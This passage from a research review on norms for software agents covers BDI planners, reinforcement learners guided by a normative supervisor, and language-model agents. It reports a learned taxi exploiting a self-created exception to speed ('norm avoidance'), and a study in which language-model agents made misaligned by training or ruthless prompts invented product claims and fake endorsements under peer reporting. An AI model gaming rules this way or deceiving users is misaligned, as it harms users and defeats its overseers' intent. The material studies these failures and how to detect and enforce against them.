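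*Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation instead. Before its Jason agent commits to a goal, the agent runs a copy of itself in a model of the environment, together with a copy of the system that tracks the norms. The simulated agent follows the real agent's preferred plans until it reaches the goal or violates a norm. If it violates a norm, the real agent searches for other ways to combine its existing plans and chooses the one that departs least from its preferences. If it finds none, it drops the goal.

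In the test, the agent crossed a grid with a restricted traffic zone. When the restriction began after step 10, the agent cut through part of the zone while this was still allowed, then went round the rest. When the restriction applied only at the start, the agent waited six steps and then took the direct route. In both cases, it used the norm's timing to find a shorter or simpler path without violating the norm.

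The first simulation is fast because it follows only one course of action, but the time needed to search for alternatives can grow exponentially. The approach also assumes that the agent has a perfect model of its environment and that nothing else changes that environment. If the model is imperfect, predictions become less reliable the further ahead the agent looks.

This agent cannot decide to violate a norm, an ability Hübner and colleagues leave for future work. On the rushed day, it would find no way to have a ticket and still get to work on time, so it would give up the goal of being on time. The Winikoff agent can accept a violation but can't foresee a forbidden state.

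### How the method compares with earlier systems

Winikoff and colleagues rate their method against seven earlier systems or approaches:

| System | Adds steps | Can violate knowingly | Considers norms when choosing a plan | Works on an unmodified BDI platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | No | No | Partly | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
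| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Their method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" stands for a cell that refers readers to the text, which describes how the system suppresses plans. Social commitments are promises between agents and usually specify no sanction.

Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, N-2APL is rated "no" for considering norms when choosing a plan, but Alechina and colleagues define a norm-aware agent as one that weighs goals, norms and sanctions before selecting a plan. Their scheduler also drops some plans because of prohibitions.

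The first column depends on what counts as adding a step. A JaCaMo agent can buy a ticket in response to an obligation if the programmer writes a plan for it. The new method also requires the programmer to write the purchase step and choose where it goes. Its advantage is that the agent buys the ticket at the right point in the journey, whereas a JaCaMo agent could board while it was still trying to buy one.

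The columns are also the features that Winikoff and colleagues set out to provide. Columns for deadlines, forbidden states and norms that arrive while the agent is running would favour other systems. N-2APL handles the first two, and Normative AgentSpeak(L) handles the third. The new method can't yet add norms at run time, because that would require adding plans to a running agent. The table also leaves out BOID, n-BDI and the López y López framework.

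### The passenger's preferences

In the fare example, the passenger compares buying a ticket with boarding at once. Suppose she anticipates a fine of 6, the average amount she would lose per trip, and the compliant plan has the label "late" on the rushed day. Her decision then depends on how she orders time and money:

| Preferences | Calm day | Rushed day |
|---|---|---|
| Faster first, then cheaper | Buys a ticket (3 against 6) | Boards without one |
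| Cheaper first, then faster | Buys a ticket (3 against 6) | Buys a ticket (3 against 6) |
| Lowest total of money and lateness | Buys a ticket (3 against 6) | Boards without one (7 against 6) |

The last row is the expected-penalty rule. The passenger who puts speed first makes the same decisions. A large enough fine would make the passenger who adds up her costs buy a ticket on the rushed day, but the one who puts speed first would board without one even if the fine were 8,000.

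Valuing the public good can also change what the passenger does. If she multiplies the fare by a weight below two thirds before adding up her costs, she buys a ticket on the rushed day too, because the fare then counts as less than 2 and lateness as 4.

But if the operator dismisses its inspectors, no positive weight will make her buy a ticket, because buying one is then always the more expensive option. The designer needs to give her a different preference, such as contributing to the public good whenever two options are equally fast. A passenger who has that preference but otherwise puts speed first buys a ticket on the calm day even without inspectors. On the rushed day, she boards without one, whether she is going to see a dying relative or going to work.

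## Norms for agents that learn: reinforcement learning and language models

A BDI passenger who knows about the fine of 60 can compare it with the price of a ticket, and can stop buying tickets as soon as she hears that the operator has dismissed its inspectors. A penalty can also change the behaviour of an agent that has no such knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that have brought higher rewards. The program receives a fine as a low reward, with no record of the rule or of why the reward was low.

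### Fines in a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which an agent can also use directly to calculate what to do. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. From 2010 onwards, Fagundes and colleagues added norms to this model. Their agent treats a violation as an action with a penalty and a chance of detection, and chooses the course of action with the highest expected value. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on their normative MDP.

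For a single trip, this calculation gives the same result as the expected-penalty rule. Over several steps it can differ. Suppose that a ticket bought in the morning also covers the trip home, and that the passenger is rushed in the morning but not in the evening:

| Morning choice | Morning cost | Evening cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Board without one | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 3 | 9 |

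A passenger who considers only the morning boards without a ticket, because that costs her 6 and buying a ticket costs 7. An MDP agent also counts the 3 she would have to spend on a ticket in the evening, so she buys one in the morning. A discount factor between 0 and 1 determines how much later costs count. If it is below one third, the evening's 3 counts for less than the 1 she saves in the morning, and she boards without a ticket.

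This agent still resembles a BDI agent in that the fine and the 10% are explicit figures in its model, and changing either can change its next decision.

### Learning from fines

A learner doesn't need those figures. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the best value it expects from the next state:

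```
Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + α × ( reward + γ × max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) )
```

Here `s` is the current state, `a` the action, `s'` the next state and `γ` the discount factor. The learning rate `α` determines how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose a passenger with a learning rate of 0.05 considers only rushed days and ignores later trips. It has already learned that buying a ticket costs 7, and its estimate for boarding without one starts at zero. The first fine lowers that estimate to −3. Two more fines in a row lower it to −5.85 and then to −8.56, which is worse than −7, so the passenger starts buying tickets.

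If the operator then dismisses its inspectors, the learner can't use the news as a BDI passenger could. It has to board four times without a fine before its estimate rises above −7, and it boards only when it picks an action at random to explore.

The learner also can't distinguish a fine from a price. A fine of 60 for travelling without a ticket has the same effect on its estimates as a charge of 60 for a private compartment, even though the operator forbids only travelling without a ticket.

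### A separate count of violations

Alcaraz objects to subtracting penalties from the reward because, if rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward will make any violation worthwhile. His architecture, π-NoCCHIO, therefore sends the learner the ordinary reward and a separate signal from a normative supervisor, which returns −1 for each violation.

The learner keeps separate estimates for the two signals, an idea that comes from an earlier norm-guided learner by Neufeld. To choose an action, it first finds those with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one among them with the highest expected reward. In one example, a taxi has to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and there is a car park nearby:

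| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h to the car park. No reward for stopping on the road, however large, would change this, because norms here take strict priority over rewards, as obligations do over desires in a social BOID agent. Leendert van der Torre, one of BOID's designers, supervised the dissertation.

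A familiar drawback of strict priority is that the learner will give up any amount of reward to avoid a tiny risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore also tests a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict learner takes the first, while the tolerant one, with a margin of 0.3, takes the second.

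### How the supervisor identifies a violation

Norms in π-NoCCHIO are formulas such as `F(stop | on_road)`, which forbids stopping when the vehicle is on the road. The exceptions come from stakeholders, such as the taxi company and the police. A set of rules called an avatar represents each stakeholder. After the taxi acts, the supervisor goes through these steps for each norm:

1. It translates the new situation into facts, for example that the vehicle is a taxi, has stopped on the road and is within 40 metres of a car park with free spaces.
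2. The avatars turn the facts into arguments. The company's avatar argues that taxis may stop on the road, which attacks the norm. The police avatar argues that there is parking nearby, which attacks the company's argument.
3. The supervisor accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers it has rejected, and continues until nothing changes.
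4. If the norm is among the accepted arguments and the taxi has not complied with it, the supervisor returns −1.

Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the supervisor accepts it and rejects the company's argument. The norm therefore still applies, and the taxi has violated it. If arguments from two stakeholders attack each other, the supervisor can use a ranking of the stakeholders to decide which to accept.

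A designer has to supply the norms and the arguments. A separate algorithm in the dissertation, ARIA, searches records of past behaviour for exceptions to a norm, but somebody still has to identify the norm first.

The learner needs the supervisor only during training, so the designer can remove the avatars afterwards, which keeps the stakeholders' information private. The deployed taxi contains estimates of rewards and violations, but none of the norms or arguments that produced them. To find out which norm led to a decision, an investigator would have to reconnect the avatars. An operator can switch an existing norm on or off if the designer allowed for this in training. A new norm requires new training, whereas a BDI agent with a suitable plan can respond to a new obligation as soon as it arrives.

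### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz trained strict and tolerant taxis on a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and walls. A taxi earns 100 points for delivering a passenger and loses 1 point per step, or half a point if it drives fast. One passenger waits by the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pick-up because the customer has to walk there. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

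| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 77 points, out of a possible 79 without violations |
| B | Time costs nothing until the pick-up, which earns its own bonus | 140.5 points, the maximum without violations |
| C | The speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | The taxis adapted to the change |
| D | There is a short cut across the pavement | The strict taxi went round, and the tolerant one took the short cut at the cost of one violation |

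In version A, the taxi lost two points because it took a step back at the wrong moment. It couldn't tell exactly when morning would end and its working hours would begin.

These results show that a learner can acquire norms with exceptions from a supervisor's signal. Both taxis used a separate count of violations, so the results do not show whether this works better than subtracting a penalty. The grid is also small enough for a learner to visit every situation many times, which a taxi in a real city could not do.

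### Exceptions that the agent creates

The taxi in version B violated no norm, but it did something its designer had not intended. The norm against speeding has an exception for a taxi that is running late with a passenger in the evening. Since waiting carried no penalty, the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID lockdowns, which was partly a way around the limits on going out. Unlike the people who broke lockdown to see their families, the new dog owners complied with the rules, but they had created the circumstances that exempted them.

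The dissertation accepts an agent's use of an exception in two cases. In one, something other than the agent caused the exception, and no fully compliant route leads to the goal. In the other, the agent caused it while pursuing a goal by compliant means and couldn't have reached that goal otherwise. As written, its definition of avoidance covers any behaviour that fails to fit either one of these cases, even if it fits the other. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle has closed the only road would then count as avoiding the norm, although the dissertation elsewhere treats this behaviour as correct. The definition works if it counts behaviour as avoidance only when neither case applies.

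To detect avoidance, the learner also estimates how likely each action is to lead to an exception. It counts as responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception likelier than another available action would have. Alcaraz compared three ways of using this information with a learner that only maximised reward:

| Method | Order of priorities | Correct in six cases |
|---|---|---|
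| Reward only | Reward | 1 |
| Lex | Violations, use of exceptions it caused, reward | 4 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but before reward it considers reaching its goals and then complying as fully as possible | 5 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but it may use an exception it caused while reaching another goal by compliant means | 6 |

In one case, an obstacle closes the direct road and a norm then permits driving on the pavement, but a longer route is also available. Lex may use the pavement because the agent didn't cause the obstacle, while Lex-C takes the longer route. In another case, a household's energy agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. It takes less to help its neighbours, which entitles it to buy. Lex-O uses that entitlement, but Lex-C does not. Alcaraz considers Lex-O's choice correct but recommends Lex-C to designers who disagree.

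The six cases are tiny environments without chance events, and each represents one combination of the factors in the definition. Lex-O's perfect score therefore shows that it applies the definition correctly, but not how well it would work with many norms or whether it would have stopped the taxi in version B from waiting.

### The learning passenger

In the fare example, a strict passenger who learned with π-NoCCHIO would buy a ticket on both days, because the supervisor counts every ride without a ticket, even when there are no inspectors. A tolerant passenger with a margin of one violation would choose by reward and buy a ticket only on the calm day, as under the expected-penalty rule.

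A strict passenger travelling to a dying relative would buy a ticket too, unless a stakeholder had supplied an argument that emergencies are an exception. A learner can also use exceptions to avoid a norm. If the operator excuses anyone who reaches the platform just as the train is leaving, the learner could learn to save 3 by finishing its coffee at home every morning and arriving at the last moment. Under Lex, it would be responsible for that exception and would arrive in time to buy a ticket.

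### Learned components inside a BDI agent

A designer can also keep the BDI cycle and use a learned model for some of its steps. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 papers that combine the two, including many that never mention BDI but describe agents with corresponding components. Of these, 81 use machine learning to represent beliefs, to plan or both, and 50 use language models.

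Learned models contribute to beliefs in several ways. A neural network can recognise objects in a camera image and pass them to the agent as beliefs. A language model can store what an agent has learned as sentences, or the designer can treat the knowledge in the model's own parameters as the agent's beliefs. Only seven papers deal with belief revision, and most of those describe methods that turn new information into beliefs without resolving conflicts with old ones.

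Agiollo and Omicini attribute the imbalance to the difficulty of verifying what a neural network does. The results of generating desires and revising beliefs need to be checked, and a network's internal workings are hard to inspect or correct. This matters for norms because many norm-aware designs handle norms mainly at those steps, where the agent turns obligations into goals and settles conflicts between them.

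A BDI agent can use advice from a learned model and still make its own decisions. In a 2021 system by Montagna and colleagues, a decision tree suggests an action to a Jason agent, which receives the suggestion as a belief. The agent then follows it or relies on plans that experts wrote. NatBDI (2024), by Ichida and colleagues, uses a neural network to interpret what a person writes, and the agent keeps its beliefs in ordinary language. ChatBDI uses a language model more narrowly, to translate between people's everyday sentences and the formal messages that BDI agents exchange.

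With such a component, a passenger agent could read "you need a ticket today" and store the requirement as a belief, and an ordinary plan could respond to it. Whether the agent followed the norm would then depend on the model's reading. If a network misread the departure board and reported that there was no time to spare, a Jason agent whose plan requires spare time would not buy a ticket, however well the plan was written. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident and suggest storing their outputs with probabilities. n-BDI could use those probabilities, but most of the designs in earlier sections could not.

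Many recent systems have no explicit BDI structure. Ricci and colleagues call this trend eliminativism, the view that higher-level concepts such as beliefs and intentions become unnecessary once the lower level works. Agiollo and Omicini consider it harmful because those concepts help engineers design and understand agents. Their argument is about engineering, so it would hold even if a language model performed just as well without a BDI structure.

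### Tests of a BDI vocabulary

A language model can produce BDI descriptions if it is given a vocabulary for them. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) define an ontology, a formal vocabulary for mental states and the relations between them. For example, a belief can motivate a desire, and an intention can fulfil a desire and specify a plan. They tested GPT-4o with and without the ontology in its prompt on 13 cases, hand-picked from more than 10,000 everyday tasks.

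Nine cases tested whether the model detected contradictions. In two, it found a contradiction with the ontology that it had missed without the ontology. In the other seven, the ontology made no difference. In one example, both versions flagged that a person can't check into a hotel while at home, but only the version with the ontology flagged buying water filters while at work. That was counted as a success, although people can order water filters online at work.

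The other four cases tested whether the model could describe an agent's mental states in the ontology's terms. When a banking app reports that someone has requested $250, the model describes a belief about the request, then a desire to pay, and then an intention to pay. However, the published output contains a loop in which the intention triggers the process that produces it.

Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it doesn't fully separate the effect of the ontology from the effect of the prompt design. They deliberately left out any rule against holding incompatible intentions. The model can therefore represent an agent that intends to buy a ticket and to catch a train, even though buying the ticket would make it miss the train. Bratman's theory rules out this combination for an agent that sees the conflict.

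In this experiment, the model described intentions but did not carry them out. The same project connects the ontology to SEMAS, a platform for rule-based agents. There, software converts the descriptions into beliefs, which trigger rules that produce actions.

### Reporting and removal among language-model agents

In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, published a study in which language-model agents had to follow norms while they competed. It used three simulated environments:

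| Environment | What the agents compete for | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Votes from 64 simulated users for their product posts | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbots | Users' preference between two replies | OpenAI's policies |
| Fishing | Fish from a shared lake that starts with 3,000 | A United Nations code of conduct |

The agents received the norms as part of their instructions. They could report one another for violations, and a reported agent could be removed, after which it earned nothing. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every main condition eight times.

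Half the agents in each population were "good" and half "bad". In one condition, Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by training a model on harmful advice and insecure computer code, neither related to the three environments. They trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code, so both groups had extra training. In three other conditions, they prompted the bad agents to compete ruthlessly, using more explicit wording in each.

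Although both groups had the same norms in their instructions, the agents trained on bad material violated them much more often. Typical violations were invented product claims and fake endorsements. Agents with a ruthless prompt violated the norms even more often. A language model judged compliance and agreed with a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents. It missed violations more often than it reported false ones, so the true violation rates were probably higher.

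Since reports can be wrong, the study compared five rules for acting on them. The scores below are for the agents trained on bad material. A score of 1 means that a rule is no better than chance at removing violators rather than compliant agents:

| Rule | What happens after a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The reported agent is out. | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
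| Checked | A small language model checks the report first. | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but a reporter whose report fails the check is out. | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's record, and a check follows once they carry enough weight. | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each further rejected report harms the reporter's record more. | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

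Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots. It punishes honest mistakes as severely as deliberate ones, so a compliant agent can lose its place for a single inaccurate report.

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3 under the reputation rules. After one accepted and two rejected reports, an agent's reputation under RepVote is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. EscRepVote counts the second rejected report double and multiplies the rejected total by a penalty factor. With a factor of 3, the reputation falls to (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 0.23.

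No rule was best in all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of them. Ye and Steinhardt write that Checked beat the naive rule in all 12, but their table shows a tie in one.

These scores measure which agents a rule removes, not whether the threat of removal makes the remaining agents comply. A population's compliance can rise simply because its violators are gone. Measuring deterrence would require comparing the violation rates of agents that knew they could be removed with those of otherwise identical agents that faced no penalty.

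### Whether a stated norm changes an intention

When a language model writes "I intend to buy a ticket", some would say that it has an intention, and others that it has only produced a sentence about one. Sceptics can point to the ontology tests, where the model described an imaginary agent's intention to pay. The model had no payment to make itself, and it could have described an intention not to pay just as fluently.

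The opposing argument is that something counts as an intention because of how it guides behaviour. A Jason agent's intention is a stack of plans in a computer's memory, and programmers call it an intention because the agent acts on it. If a language-model agent writes a sentence in its notes stating its plan, reads it before each step and acts on it, the sentence guides the agent's behaviour in much the same way.

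This argument is persuasive for software, but it applies only where the sentence actually guides the behaviour. A model could write down a plan and then act for unrelated reasons, or act on a plan it never wrote down. Ye and Steinhardt note that agents need not put their reasoning into words.

A change in behaviour isn't enough either. The π-NoCCHIO taxi obeys norms without representing any plan, and a language model might buy a ticket just because the word "ticket" appeared in its instructions. Bratman's account suggests stronger evidence, since an intention should lead an agent to look for means, rule out conflicting options and persist through setbacks. For a language-model passenger that has read the ticket norm and written "buy a ticket" in its notes, one could make these changes and observe what it does:

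| Change | If the norm changed an intention | If it changed only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket machine breaks. | It looks for another way to buy a ticket. | It mentions the ticket and boards. |
| The experimenter deletes the norm but leaves the notes. | It still buys a ticket. | It boards without one. |
| The experimenter changes the notes to "board at once". | It boards without a ticket, or notices the conflict with the norm. | Its behaviour stays the same. |
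| It has to decide when to leave home. | It allows time to buy a ticket. | It leaves at the same time as before. |

The experimenter would also need two controls. A reworded norm should have the same effect, and a remark about tickets that imposes no duty should have none. Even then, one failed test wouldn't prove that the passenger had no intention, because a passenger that ignores its edited notes may be keeping its intention elsewhere, such as in the model's internal state.

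Neither study ran tests like these. Zuppiroli and colleagues examined only descriptions, and although Ye and Steinhardt examined actions, their main comparison gave both groups the same norms and varied the training or the prompt. That comparison shows that stating a norm doesn't guarantee compliance. It doesn't show how much of the good agents' compliance came from the norm, because they might have made honest product claims without being told to.
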